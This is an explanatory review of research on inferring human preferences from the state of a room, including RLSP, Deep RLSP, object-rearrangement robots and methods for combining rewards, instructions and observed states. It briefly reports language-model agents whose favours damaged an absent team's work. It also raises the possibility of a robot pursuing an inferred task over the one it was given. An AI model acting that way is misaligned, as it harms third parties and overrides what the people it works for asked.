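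In the *apples* world, the proxy reward was zero everywhere. The robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice began. Apples don't get into a basket unless someone puts them there, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted them there and went to pick more. The penalties could never produce this behaviour, because they only discourage change. Shah and colleagues aren't sure that this behaviour is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gives it.

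In the *batteries* world, the train stops after 10 steps without a fresh battery. Alice began with two spare batteries. When the robot arrived, one was left and the train was running. In the easy version, the proxy rewards a running train as well as standing at the purple door. In the hard version, it rewards only the door. Both penalties count using the last battery as damage, so in the hard version the robot lets the train run down. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, because the state it observed was consistent with both. Both inferences led the robot to put the last battery in the train, so the ambiguity did no harm here, though it might in a house where Alice keeps batteries for a torch.

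These results are good evidence that the idea can work, but they give little indication of how often it would, because Shah and colleagues built the worlds to display the method's properties, wrote the features by hand and told the robot exactly where Alice had started. They also tuned λ for all the methods.

Penalties can also prevent wanted changes outside gridworlds. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that asked for help fell by the same amount. Because this penalty applied only to harm, a penalty on every kind of change would probably have suppressed more help. Automatic feedback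 about what an earlier action had broken seemed to work better, because agents could keep granting favours and choose safer ways to do them.

### A vase that Alice would never have reached

RLSP failed in the last world because the vase stood far from Alice's route. She went from the bottom left corner to a black door, and no sensible path between them passed the vase. The robot broke the vase on its way to the purple door.

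Suppose Alice's normal route had a reward of −4 and the best route through the vase would have had a reward of −12. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have broken it with probability e⁻¹²/(e⁻¹² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0003. The vase was almost certain to survive whether or not she cared about it, so the posterior that she cares moves only from 0.5 to 0.5001. This inference is correct given what the robot knows, but the robot goes wrong when it treats the absence of evidence as permission to break the vase, since a weight near zero puts almost no penalty on doing so. The cruder penalties succeed because they apply whether or not there is evidence that Alice cares.

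Shah and colleagues then ran the same test with a robot that did not know where Alice had started and considered every starting state equally likely. This robot avoided the vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to the black door runs through the vase. Continuing the example, suppose the robot gives equal probability to the corner and the purple door, and that from the purple door the straight route costs 2 and the detour 4. An indifferent Alice now leaves the vase intact with probability 0.5 × 0.9997 + 0.5 × 0.119 ≈ 0.56, and an Alice who cares does so with probability 0.98. The posterior that she cares rises to 0.64.

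Surprisingly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice started. If she started in the corner, the unbroken vase is no evidence about her wishes, and the robot is right by luck. Still, assuming many possible starting points is closer to life in a real house, where people have come through the room from many directions over the years and any of them could have knocked the vase over. The robot that knew Alice's starting point based its conclusions on a single walk. In the first room, removing that knowledge also corrected the mistaken weight on carpets, but it reduced the penalty for broken vases, because from many starting points Alice would never have gone near the vase. The robot still behaved well in the other worlds.

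### How long has Alice been here?

The robot also has to assume T, the number of steps Alice took before it arrived. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed T while keeping the true one fixed. When the robot assumed too few steps, it learned little and did worse, because one or two actions could serve many different goals. In the vase example, a robot that thinks Alice has only just walked in has no reason to treat the unbroken vase as evidence that she avoided breaking it.

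Assuming too long a past has opposite effects on the robot's inferences about what to avoid and what to do. Suppose one Alice minds a broken vase by 5 points and another by 50. An intact vase after one crossing hardly distinguishes them, but after 30 crossings the stronger dislike has a posterior probability of 0.81, because the milder Alice would probably have broken the vase by then. A robot that overestimates the number of crossings will therefore overestimate how much Alice minds, and the usual result is an unnecessary detour.

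With apples, the same error makes the robot pick too few. Suppose an apple is worth either 1 point more than the effort of picking it or exactly as much as the effort, so that Alice picks one at each opportunity with probability 0.73 or 0.5, respectively. If the robot finds two apples and thinks she had two opportunities, the posterior probability that she wants apples is 0.68. If it thinks she had ten, the probability is 0.015, since someone who wanted apples would have picked far more. In the batteries world, the charge left in the train showed that Alice had put the battery in two steps earlier. A robot that believed she had been there for 100 steps had to infer that she waited until the 98th to do so, which hardly any reward would explain. Even then, performance fell only to about the level of the literal proxy.

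Shah and colleagues warn that this tolerance may be specific to gridworlds. People make plans that take months, and a robot that sees only the last part of one may infer a bad reward. The formula also assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives, so whatever the robot finds counts as her final result. In Shah's example, a robot delivered the day before Alice moves house would conclude that she likes living among cardboard boxes. Shah said in the TalkRL interview that it would be equally reasonable to treat the state as a snapshot from a life that goes on indefinitely.

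The interviewer, Robin Chauhan, raised a larger version of the apple problem: the world contains hunger and traffic accidents, which nobody wants a robot to preserve. Shah replied that a robot that could see the whole world would also see the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, and would infer that people care a good deal about eating. But if it assumed people are noisily rational, it might also conclude from the size of aid budgets that Western countries care only a little whether people elsewhere eat. Shah thought that this was perhaps not what we would want the robot to learn, but that it was in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do rather than what they say.

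### What is the method for?

In *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Shah was a student, announced Shah's longer AI Alignment Forum article about the work. Shah wrote that the work had the modest aim of preventing some bad outcomes and learning more of what people want without asking more of them. The inferred reward was not meant for a powerful system to maximise. Without a good model of the mistakes people make, such a system couldn't do better than people already do, so it should mostly leave things as they are.

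A reader found the comparison with impact penalties confusing, because those penalties are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe and inferring preferences from the state is not. Shah agreed that the method could not simply replace them. An impact penalty requires no knowledge of anyone's values, but Shah suspected that any penalty strong enough to prevent a catastrophe would also stop the agent from doing much that is useful. Inferring preferences gives up that neutrality about values but lets the agent tell a wanted change from an unwanted one. Another reader suggested that the agent could skip simulating the past and simply avoid whatever would be hard to undo. Shah answered that almost everything we want done is hard to undo, and so are many things we don't care about.

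A reader asked Shah what would prevent catastrophe in a system that used RLSP. Shah said that the method might form part of an agent that follows human norms, but claimed only that the state of the world holds a lot of information about what people care about and that an algorithm can extract some of it. Shah admitted to having no explanation of how this leads to safe AI. The reader also asked whether recording many people for a year and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might work better. Shah expected that it would, because it would have far more data and because small errors in the robot's model of the world, its features or the actions it thinks people can take cause large errors in the reward RLSP infers. Shah added that both methods would be bad as things stood.

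## Does reading preferences from a state work outside small test worlds?

Exact RLSP keeps a running total for every state the world can be in. Alice's room has 11 states, but a simulated animal with several joints has infinitely many, because each joint can be at any angle and turn at any speed. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Deep RLSP, therefore samples a few hundred plausible pasts instead of adding together every possible one. It generates these pasts by working backwards from the observed state.

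### Backwards, then forwards

Each step back takes two predictions. An *inverse policy* predicts which action the person has just taken, given the state that followed. An *inverse dynamics model* then predicts the state in which the person took it. Repeating the two predictions fills in a whole past:

P(past | s₀, w) = Π P(a_t | s_{t+1}, w) × P(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1})

Both predictors are neural networks. The inverse dynamics model learns from recordings of mostly random movement. The inverse policy has to match the current guess at the person's reward weights. The algorithm therefore trains an ordinary policy on that guess, runs it in a simulator and learns which actions lead to which states.

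The algorithm then goes to the start of each simulated past and runs forwards again, using the policy that suits the current weights. It changes the weights in proportion to

(average feature counts of the backward runs) − (average feature counts of the forward runs)

Suppose the robot finds Alice's vase whole after a single crossing and currently gives broken vases a weight of 0. It makes 200 runs in each direction, as Lindner and colleagues did. The vase should not break in any of the backward runs, because it would still be broken when the robot found it. It breaks in about 176 of the forward runs, because someone who doesn't mind breaking it takes the straight route 88% of the time. The backward rate minus the forward rate is 0 − 0.88 = −0.88, the same gradient that exact RLSP computes.

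The features also come from a neural network. An *autoencoder* learns to describe each state by 30 numbers from which it can rebuild the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. With only one observed state, s₀, a network that computed the reward directly could give s₀ a reward of 1 and every other state 0, which would be a useless explanation. Exact RLSP prevents this with hand-written features. The autoencoder also prevents this because it learns its 30 numbers from other data before the algorithm uses s₀.

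Exact RLSP also needs to know how long Alice had been acting, but Deep RLSP is less sensitive to this. It starts with pasts one step long and lengthens them to ten. The length matters less because the inverse models learn from runs that begin anywhere, so the algorithm ignores where the person started, which loses some evidence. For example, a robot that sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she started in New York than if she started in Tokyo. Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results, probably because small errors in each backward step add up.

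### Cheetahs and a pendulum

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in a physics simulator, on tasks such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run or keeping a pole upright. They trained a program on the true reward to stand in for Alice, and gave Deep RLSP only 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. They then trained a new policy on the reward that Deep RLSP inferred and scored it by the true reward.

One comparison method averages the features of the observed states and rewards the agent for being in similar states, without considering how anyone got there. Another, GAIL, is an established way to imitate demonstrations. For each observed state, GAIL also received the action taken and the state that followed. With ten observed states, the average scores over three runs were:

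| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Averaged features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP's average pendulum score stayed between 303 and 339 however many states it was given. These averages are misleading because their standard errors are about as large as the averages. With three runs, that can only happen if one run kept the pole up nearly the whole time and the other two dropped it almost at once. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to hop but often fell over. When a fall ended the run, the hopper scored no more than 72, compared with 3,274 for the policy trained on the true reward.

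Averaging ignores the past, yet it did about as well as Deep RLSP at running forward and much better at running backward. This is probably because a state in this simulator includes the speed of every joint as well as its position. A single state of a running cheetah therefore already shows it running, and an agent that tries to stay in similar states will run too. The running scores are evidence that one state can specify a behaviour, but they are little evidence that simulating the past helps.

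The better evidence for simulating the past comes from two skills, balancing and jumping, that another program had discovered without any reward. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and edge forward, though it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell on its back. Averaging produced nothing that resembled balancing. Deep RLSP matched the jumping skill fairly well only with 50 states, since one moment in mid-air doesn't show the whole jump. Lindner and colleagues judged both skills by watching videos, because there was no true reward to score them against and a numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive.

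The inferred reward also had a weakness common in hand-written proxies, in that it led to good behaviour only while the agent optimised it weakly. When the team trained a policy on the balancing reward for longer, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

In all these tests, the agent has to copy what the observed program was doing. A preference about a vase is different because the agent must leave the vase alone while doing its own task. Lindner and colleagues tested this kind of preference only in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, where Deep RLSP behaved the same way as exact RLSP. They supplied the hand-written features there, because nothing about the cell with the purple door would lead an autoencoder to treat it as important. So their experiments never tested whether the method can infer preferences about side effects using learned features, as a robot in a real house would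 have to.

The gridworlds also showed where averaging fails. In the batteries world, averaging produced a preference for leaving batteries unused, because one was still lying there. In the vase room, it gave broken vases zero weight because the observed state contained none. If the feature had counted unbroken vases instead, averaging would probably have protected them.

### Rooms that people have arranged

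A kitchen cupboard is also a state that somebody has optimised, and researchers working on tidying robots try to learn from it where the next item should go. They collect arrangements from many people and train a program to find the patterns, and rarely simulate how a cupboard came to look as it does.

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, asked 75 people to arrange simulated scenes, including a dining table and an office desk. Their program, NeatNet, used arrangements from 67 of these people to learn how to summarise a person's arrangement in a short list of numbers, so that people with similar habits get similar numbers. For the dining table, the numbers for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

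NeatNet was then tested on the other eight people. When it had to place one missing item on the table, it was off by 2.6 cm on average, compared with 10.4 cm for a program that used everybody's average position. Knowing the individual helped with the fork (1.2 cm against 15.1 cm) but not with the plate (2.0 cm against 1.6 cm), presumably because nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place. The testers gave NeatNet's tidied scenes 8.8 out of 10 and exact copies of their own arrangements 8.5. With eight testers, that difference means little, but summarising each person so briefly did not lower NeatNet's ratings.

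A robot that puts away groceries usually finds the cupboard half full. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) trained a program, *ConSOR*, to infer the sorting scheme from the items already in place. The scheme could be by kind of object, by shop category, by how people handle the objects, or one of everything in each box. A single item can reveal the scheme, as in one scene where a spoon sits apart from the other kitchen items, which makes sense only if the owner sorts by handling. ConSOR completed 98% to 100% of new scenes without misplacing anything, depending on the scheme, and at least 91% when the objects were also new to it. However, the researchers had generated the scenes from the four schemes, so every item already in place followed its scheme exactly.

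People are less consistent than that. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements of fridges, pantries, dressers and similar furniture from 72 people. ConSOR put only 37% of items where the person had put them, and 31% when the type of furniture layout was missing from its training data. NeatNet scored 28%, although it had little training data for each piece of furniture. The best program, built on GPT-4, reached 59% using five earlier arrangements by the same person and whatever was already on the shelves. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

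A placement counts as wrong in these percentages even if the owner would have been equally happy with it, so Ramachandruni and Chernova also had 108 people compare the predictions of four programs with the owner's earlier arrangements. Depending on the type of furniture, 38% to 61% of the raters thought that the GPT-4 program had matched the owner's preferences perfectly. For furniture with identical shelves both side by side and above one another, 27% thought that no program had. Some of these raters remarked that they couldn't tell what the owner's preferences were, so part of the error may come from the earlier arrangements themselves.

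The GPT-4 program could also mistake an accident for a preference, such as a coffee mug that had once ended up in the fridge. ConSOR avoids this only because a person specifies which items are already in their proper places. It is easy to say that a bag of new groceries still needs putting away, but hard to say whether a jumper on the back of a chair belongs there. RLSP simulates the past to separate what people arranged from what merely ended up somewhere, and these programs lack that step.

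Newer systems still assume that much of a room's layout is intentional. *RoboTidy* (2025) describes a robot that scans containers, has a vision-language model note what each one holds, and sorts loose objects to match. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) makes a useful change by letting the robot decline to place an object. Earlier programs assumed that every object they saw belonged somewhere in or on the furniture, so they would have put a mug in the fridge even if it didn't belong there.

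### Why people put things where they do

A robot that copies an arrangement without knowing the reason for it may misplace objects in a different room. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange objects in a simulated kitchen and living room and then rate their agreement with statements about their reasons. The statements covered whether an item fits the space, whether it is easy to reach, whether it belongs with its neighbours, and whether other people would expect to find it there. Participants agreed most with the statements about fitting the space and being easy to reach.

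They agreed much less about the arrangements. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of different placements either of them made. The average was 0.27, which means that two people who each placed ten objects would agree on about four. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because a fridge or a stove leaves fewer sensible choices.

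The four reasons often favor putting an object in the same place. Someone may keep mugs by the kettle because there is room there, or because it saves a few steps every morning. These motives would lead to different placements only if the person moved to a kitchen where the kettle stands in a cramped corner. For a robot that sees only the first kitchen, both explanations fit equally well, just as both penalties for red-eye flights fitted Alice's choice of ticket.

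Some placements didn't reflect a preference for the location. One participant put objects on the coffee table because they didn't seem to belong in the living room. A robot that saw the finished scene would conclude that this person keeps them there.

Fashae and colleagues also built a planner that weighs the four considerations, and tried it on four participants chosen for their different priorities. The planner put 40% to 90% of objects in the same receptacle as the participant did. The weights came from the questionnaires, so the result suggests that a person's reasons help to predict an arrangement. The experiment did not test whether a robot could work out the reasons from the arrangement, which is harder.

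### How people read traces

People make such inferences all the time, and psychologists have tested how. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people 23 drawings of rooms, each laid out as a 7 × 7 grid. Every room had three possible destinations in its corners, up to three doors, and a small pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped. Participants judged which door that person had entered through and where they were going.

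The researchers compared these judgements with a model that has the same structure as RLSP. It considers every path the person could have taken and adds up the probabilities:

P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(crumbs | path) P(path | door, goal)

The model assumes that people walk efficiently and are equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere on their path. Suppose the crumbs are on a square that every efficient path to one corner crosses, and that these paths are 5 squares long from the first door and 10 from the second. The probability that the crumbs land on that square is then 1/5 if the person started at the first door and 1/10 if they started at the second. If both doors were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person started at the first is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.67.

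The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average judgements at 0.94, and matched their uncertain answers as well as their confident ones. A statistical rule that used only the number of doors and the distances of the doors and goals from the crumbs reached 0.49 for the goal judgements, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers. In a second experiment, 160 participants also saw which doors or goals the person had used on nine earlier visits. The correlation was 0.91, so participants combined the person's past habits with the new traces much as Bayes' rule would.

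Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which supports the idea that people answer such questions by reconstructing what happened. The correlation was lower, at 0.76, when 40 participants had to decide whether two piles of crumbs came from one person or two. With only 15 rooms, it could plausibly have been from 0.43 to 0.91.

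A high correlation here means that people reason as the model does. It doesn't show that they are right, because no one had actually walked through these rooms, so there was no true answer to check against. The instructions also told participants that the person had gone directly to one of the goals, which is the model's main assumption. In a real house, an observer has to guess whether the person was heading anywhere in particular.

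Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review related experiments on what else people can infer from a scene. People take order as a sign that someone has been at work, but much less so when a natural force such as gravity could have produced it. RLSP makes a similar distinction when it ignores dust and the position of a moving train. Children who see a dresser with some drawers open can judge whether the person who opened them knew where to look. RLSP cannot represent what Alice knew, because it assumes that she could see the whole state of the room, so it would have to attribute the open drawers to what she wanted.

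People also leave objects as messages. A small item on a chair shows that the seat is taken, although it blocks nobody and took almost no effort to put there. The message works because people expect one another to wonder why the item is there. A robot that judged preferences by effort might well clear it away.

The unbroken vase is harder for the robot to learn from because the evidence is the absence of a trace. *What happened here?* examined whether children can reason from a conspicuous lack of evidence, and proposes that they do so by working out what each possible action would have left behind. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate the knowledge this takes with an upside-down cup. If the cup is full of rice and someone lifts it and puts it back, some grains will probably remain on the table, but if it holds a few large stones, the person may leave nothing behind. A clean table is therefore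 good evidence that nobody lifted the cup if it holds rice, but not if it holds stones.

### What a lived-in home would add

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a robot infer from the state of an occupied home what it should leave alone, then checked its inferences with the residents. In the tidying studies by Kapelyukh and Johns, Ramachandruni and Chernova, and Fashae and colleagues, participants arranged scenes on a screen at a researcher's request. The researchers measured where a program put objects, but not what a robot disturbed while moving them.

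A camera in a home would also supply less information than a simulator. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) points out that an unlimited number of past events could have led to the scene in one ordinary photograph. It also uses heat and ultraviolet images, which can show where someone has recently touched things. These traces narrow the possibilities considerably, but they fade. They would help a robot work out what happened at breakfast, but not that everyone has walked round a vase for ten years.

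Deep RLSP also relies on an exact simulator, and nobody has one for a house. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model learned from recorded movement, the inferred reward and policy did not transfer to the actual environment. Learned models have improved greatly since 2021, so this obstacle may now be smaller.

Better models would not help with a state that nobody chose. Lindner and colleagues assume that a single person produced the state, but most homes have several people whose preferences conflict. A vase on a high shelf may be a compromise between someone who wants it on display and someone who wants it out of a child's reach, and the algorithm would infer that one person wanted it exactly there. Even a person who lives alone may not have the home they want. In another of the team's examples, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a robot could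 hardly infer from the mess how clean he would like it. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect people to keep supplying part of the reward, with the state of the room reducing how much they have to supply.

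## How can evidence from rewards, words and states be combined?

If people go on supplying part of the reward, as Lindner and colleagues expect, a household agent will have evidence from a written reward, the state of the rooms, and whatever people say to it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* handles all of these in the same way, by treating each thing a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on.

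To learn from a choice, the agent needs the set of options and a *grounding*, which maps each option to behaviour that a reward function can score. Switching off maps to the robot's path so far, followed by standing still. Letting it carry on maps to the path it was about to take. The person is noisily rational about the results:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r̄(c)) / Σ exp(β × r̄(c′))

Here r̄(c) is the average reward of the behaviour that option c maps to, and the sum runs over all the options.

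| Evidence | The choice | The other options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The reward the designer wrote | Other rewards the designer could have written | The agent's behaviour under that reward in the training environment |
| Observed state | The state the agent finds | Other states the person could have left | Every past that ends in that state, all counted equally |
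| Instruction | The sentence the person used | Other sentences about the task | Every path that fits the sentence, all counted equally |

The first row of the table is inverse reward design unchanged, but the second differs from RLSP. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that could have led to the state. The second row's version averages the rewards of those pasts before taking the exponential, so a past in which the person acted foolishly counts as much as one in which they acted sensibly.

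Suppose Alice could have left the vase whole either by taking the detour, with a penalty of 4, or by wandering about the room, with a penalty of 12. Going straight has a penalty of 2 and breaks the vase, which adds 5 if she cares about it. RLSP gives the wandering almost no weight, because hardly anyone would do it, so the probability that she cares stays at 0.89. The choice version weights both ways equally and sets the penalty for leaving the vase whole at their average, 8. This overestimates the trouble she took and raises the probability to 0.99. Equal weighting also discards what the robot knows about how likely chance events are, so it treats a freak gust of wind as no less likely to have broken a vase than Alice was.

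### Multiplying the evidence

If the pieces of evidence are independent once the true reward is fixed, the agent can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. In a simulated example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments left many candidate rewards plausible, some of which produced bad paths in other environments. After the robot also received one improved path and one comparison between two paths, every remaining candidate produced the right path in all four environments.

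More evidence doesn't always help this much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either one alone when neither source's ambiguity is a finer version of the other's. Most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so it helps to have evidence from several environments. A proxy and a state can come from different ones. If Alice wrote her proxy for a room without a vase, it is evidence of how she weighs speed against grass, and the unbroken vase in the next room is evidence about vases.

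The independence assumption fails when a person can choose how to respond. Suppose Alice could either push the robot onto a different path or switch it off, and every path she could push it onto crosses lava. If she switches it off, her choice not to push is further evidence that lava is bad. Simulated agents that took this into account had lower regret. But when the simulated person picked the kind of response at random, agents that treated it as evidence did much worse.

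### What the speaker could have said

The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning for conversation in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He argued that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating and therefore trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver says they are low on petrol, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the driver infers that it is open. The speaker can cancel the inference by adding that the station may be shut.

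A robot told not to go into the water could likewise obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the robot should infer that it still has a job to do.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, treat the speaker as a reward designer who picks words for what the listener will do after hearing them. Their example is a guide who helps a tourist choose mushrooms. The guide can give an *instruction* ("take the spotted red one") or a *description* ("blue ones are bad"). If the tourist will visit H patches and the guide can see only the first, the value of an utterance is

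(1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in a later patch

In simulations, instructions worked best for a single patch, and guides used only descriptions once H, which measures how far ahead the guide was thinking, was above 2. The listener can infer the guide's preferences from the utterance, but has to know H. A listener who mistook advice about one patch for general advice did worse than one who took the words literally. A listener who inferred H together with the reward avoided this problem.

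In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) then asked 99 participants to guide tourists with different itineraries. The participants produced 2,772 utterances, and all but three people mixed instructions with descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. From a single utterance, a literal listener earned 0.79 per later patch, and a listener that inferred both H and the reward earned 0.94, roughly half of the 1.75 or so it would earn by always picking the best mushroom. Most of the improvement came from instructions, which give little information about later patches if taken literally. The model also predicted that guides would exaggerate when that would help, for example by giving spots a value of 2 when the true value was 1. People often preferred the true statement, so a listener could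 safely infer more from descriptions than this one did.

Participants chose their utterances from menus. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, collected free text instead, from 813 games in which one player described flights for another to book. Their model assumes that a speaker's words partly pick out a flight and partly describe what the speaker likes:

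P(words | reward) = α × P(words, to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words, to describe the reward)

Suppose the best flight is both the only JetBlue flight and the most expensive one, and the user asks for "the JetBlue flight". The choice of flight fits a user who likes JetBlue and a user who likes expensive flights equally well. If "JetBlue" and "expensive" also identify the flight equally well, each word has a probability of 0.5 in the first term. In the second term, suppose a JetBlue fan says "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 and a fan of expensive flights says it with probability 0.1. With α = 0.5, the overall probability of saying "JetBlue" is 0.7 for the JetBlue fan and 0.3 for the fan of expensive flights, so the wording makes it more likely that the user likes JetBlue.

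Lin and colleagues measured how often the inferred reward picked the right flight from three new ones. It did so 52.8% of the time when the model used only the flight a user wanted, 57.8% when it used only the user's description, and 59.1% when it used both. A model that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would have scored 60.2%. Descriptions helped most in the early rounds. In later rounds, users were still mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new flight they wanted gave evidence about all eight. These figures come from the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so they make the method look better than it would across all games. But the descriptions were interpreted by BERT, a language model that is now very old, and a newer one might do better.

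Words also have an advantage over a proxy reward because people can talk about things that aren't present. Alice could warn the robot about lava even though her map has none, but only if she thought of it.

### When the state and the task disagree

Each piece of evidence so far has narrowed the candidates, but evidence can also conflict. A reward inferred from the state of a room usually favours leaving things alone, while Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. Shah and colleagues computed the final reward by adding λ times the proxy to the inferred reward, but sometimes no value of λ works. Suppose the robot starts at a black door in the top left corner of the small room. It infers from the state that being at that door is worth 12 points to Alice and a broken vase is worth −3. Under her proxy, the straight route to the purple door earns 8 points and the detour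 earns 6.

| Behaviour | Final reward | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the black door | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Take the detour | 6λ | 6 | 12 |
| Go straight and break the vase | 8λ − 3 | 5 | 13 |

The robot stays where it is when λ is below about 1.9 and breaks the vase when λ is above that. It never takes the detour. In a real house, there would also be no true reward to tune λ against.

Shah and colleagues also tried a method that looks more principled, running RLSP with a prior centred on the proxy. This makes the conflict harder to see by moving it into the prior. The prior assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles the proxy, but she most likely wrote the proxy to get something changed. The two methods performed about equally well, though adding the rewards was slightly more robust.

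They also proposed splitting Alice's reward into her own task (go to the black door) and the frame conditions (don't break vases). The robot would ignore her task and maximise the frame conditions plus λ times the proxy. In the example, staying put is then worth 0, and the robot takes the detour for any λ below 1.5.

To separate frame conditions from task goals, Shah and colleagues suggest that future work treat the room as the result of several people pursuing different goals, or of one person pursuing several subgoals. If Alice was heading for the black door and Bob for the window, and both walked round the vase, then they share only their care for the vase. However, shared preferences won't always be frame conditions, since everyone in a house may want dinner cooked. Some frame conditions may also not be shared. Perhaps only Alice minds if someone moves the papers on her desk.

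### Two confident sources

Conflicts can also arise when the agent misunderstands one of its sources. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, the agent has confidently drawn at least one wrong conclusion from her words or her eating habits.

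Multiplying likelihoods can then favour an answer that neither source supports. Suppose her words have a likelihood of 0.99 if she wants toast, 0.01 if she wants pasta and 0.00001 if she wants cake, and her past meals have the same likelihoods with toast and cake swapped. The products are 0.0000099 for toast, 0.0000099 for cake and 0.0001 for pasta. With equal priors, the agent gives pasta a probability of 0.83.

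Averaging the two rewards has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how each reward is scaled. In another of the team's examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The flights cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. The reward inferred from her words has a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the one inferred from her past purchases has a penalty of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The average is 5 per dollar and 5 per hour, which favours the $2 flight. Dividing the second reward by 9 doesn't change which flight it favours, but if the agent does this before averaging, the average favours the $9 flight.

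Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore set four requirements for a combined posterior:

- It should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case errors affect single features.
- It should include all the trade-offs between those the two sources imply, such as every value of an hour between the two in the flight example.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too.
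- The behaviours that the two sources favour should appear about equally often.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviours they produce instead of their weights. It draws a random proportion b and simulates a set of runs, each of which follows the first reward with probability b and otherwise the second. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one person had produced it. This gives one sample from the posterior, and the algorithm repeats the process to draw more. They prove that following any reward in this posterior is, on average, no worse by the true reward than following the worse of the two inputs, though this guarantee is weak if that input is very bad.

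MIRD meets the last two requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates runs for every mixture of individual weights. It meets the first two and the last, but only a weak form of the third.

The team compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. No step is reversible. The agent received a penalty for actions that would prevent it from satisfying other rewards in the posterior.

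In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, since neither reward on its own would lead to pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because Alice might care about neither cake nor toast. Which choice is right depends on how much one trusts the sources. When one reward favoured toast more strongly than the other favoured cake, adding the two rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the most likely to make dough and stop there, although they sometimes did nothing.

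Only one test used a reward that RLSP had inferred from a state. The kitchen in that test already contained a cake, and the written reward also favoured cake, so the inferred and written rewards agreed. The tests therefore never covered the conflict that Shah and colleagues had found between a state and a task.

### Asking instead of averaging

An agent that stops after making dough has done everything useful under both rewards, and its next step would prevent it from satisfying one of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to get more information before taking that step. It shouldn't ask about everything in advance, because a robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it can bake a cake. Their experiments tested whether the agent kept its options open, but didn't test whether it asked for more information.

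Booking a flight is also hard to undo, but to choose one the agent only needs to know how much an hour is worth to Alice. The $1 flight is best if she values an hour at less than $0.25, the $2 flight if she values it between $0.25 and about $1.33, the $6 flight between about $1.33 and $3, and the $9 flight above $3. The agent can find this out by asking her one question, whereas the result of averaging depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

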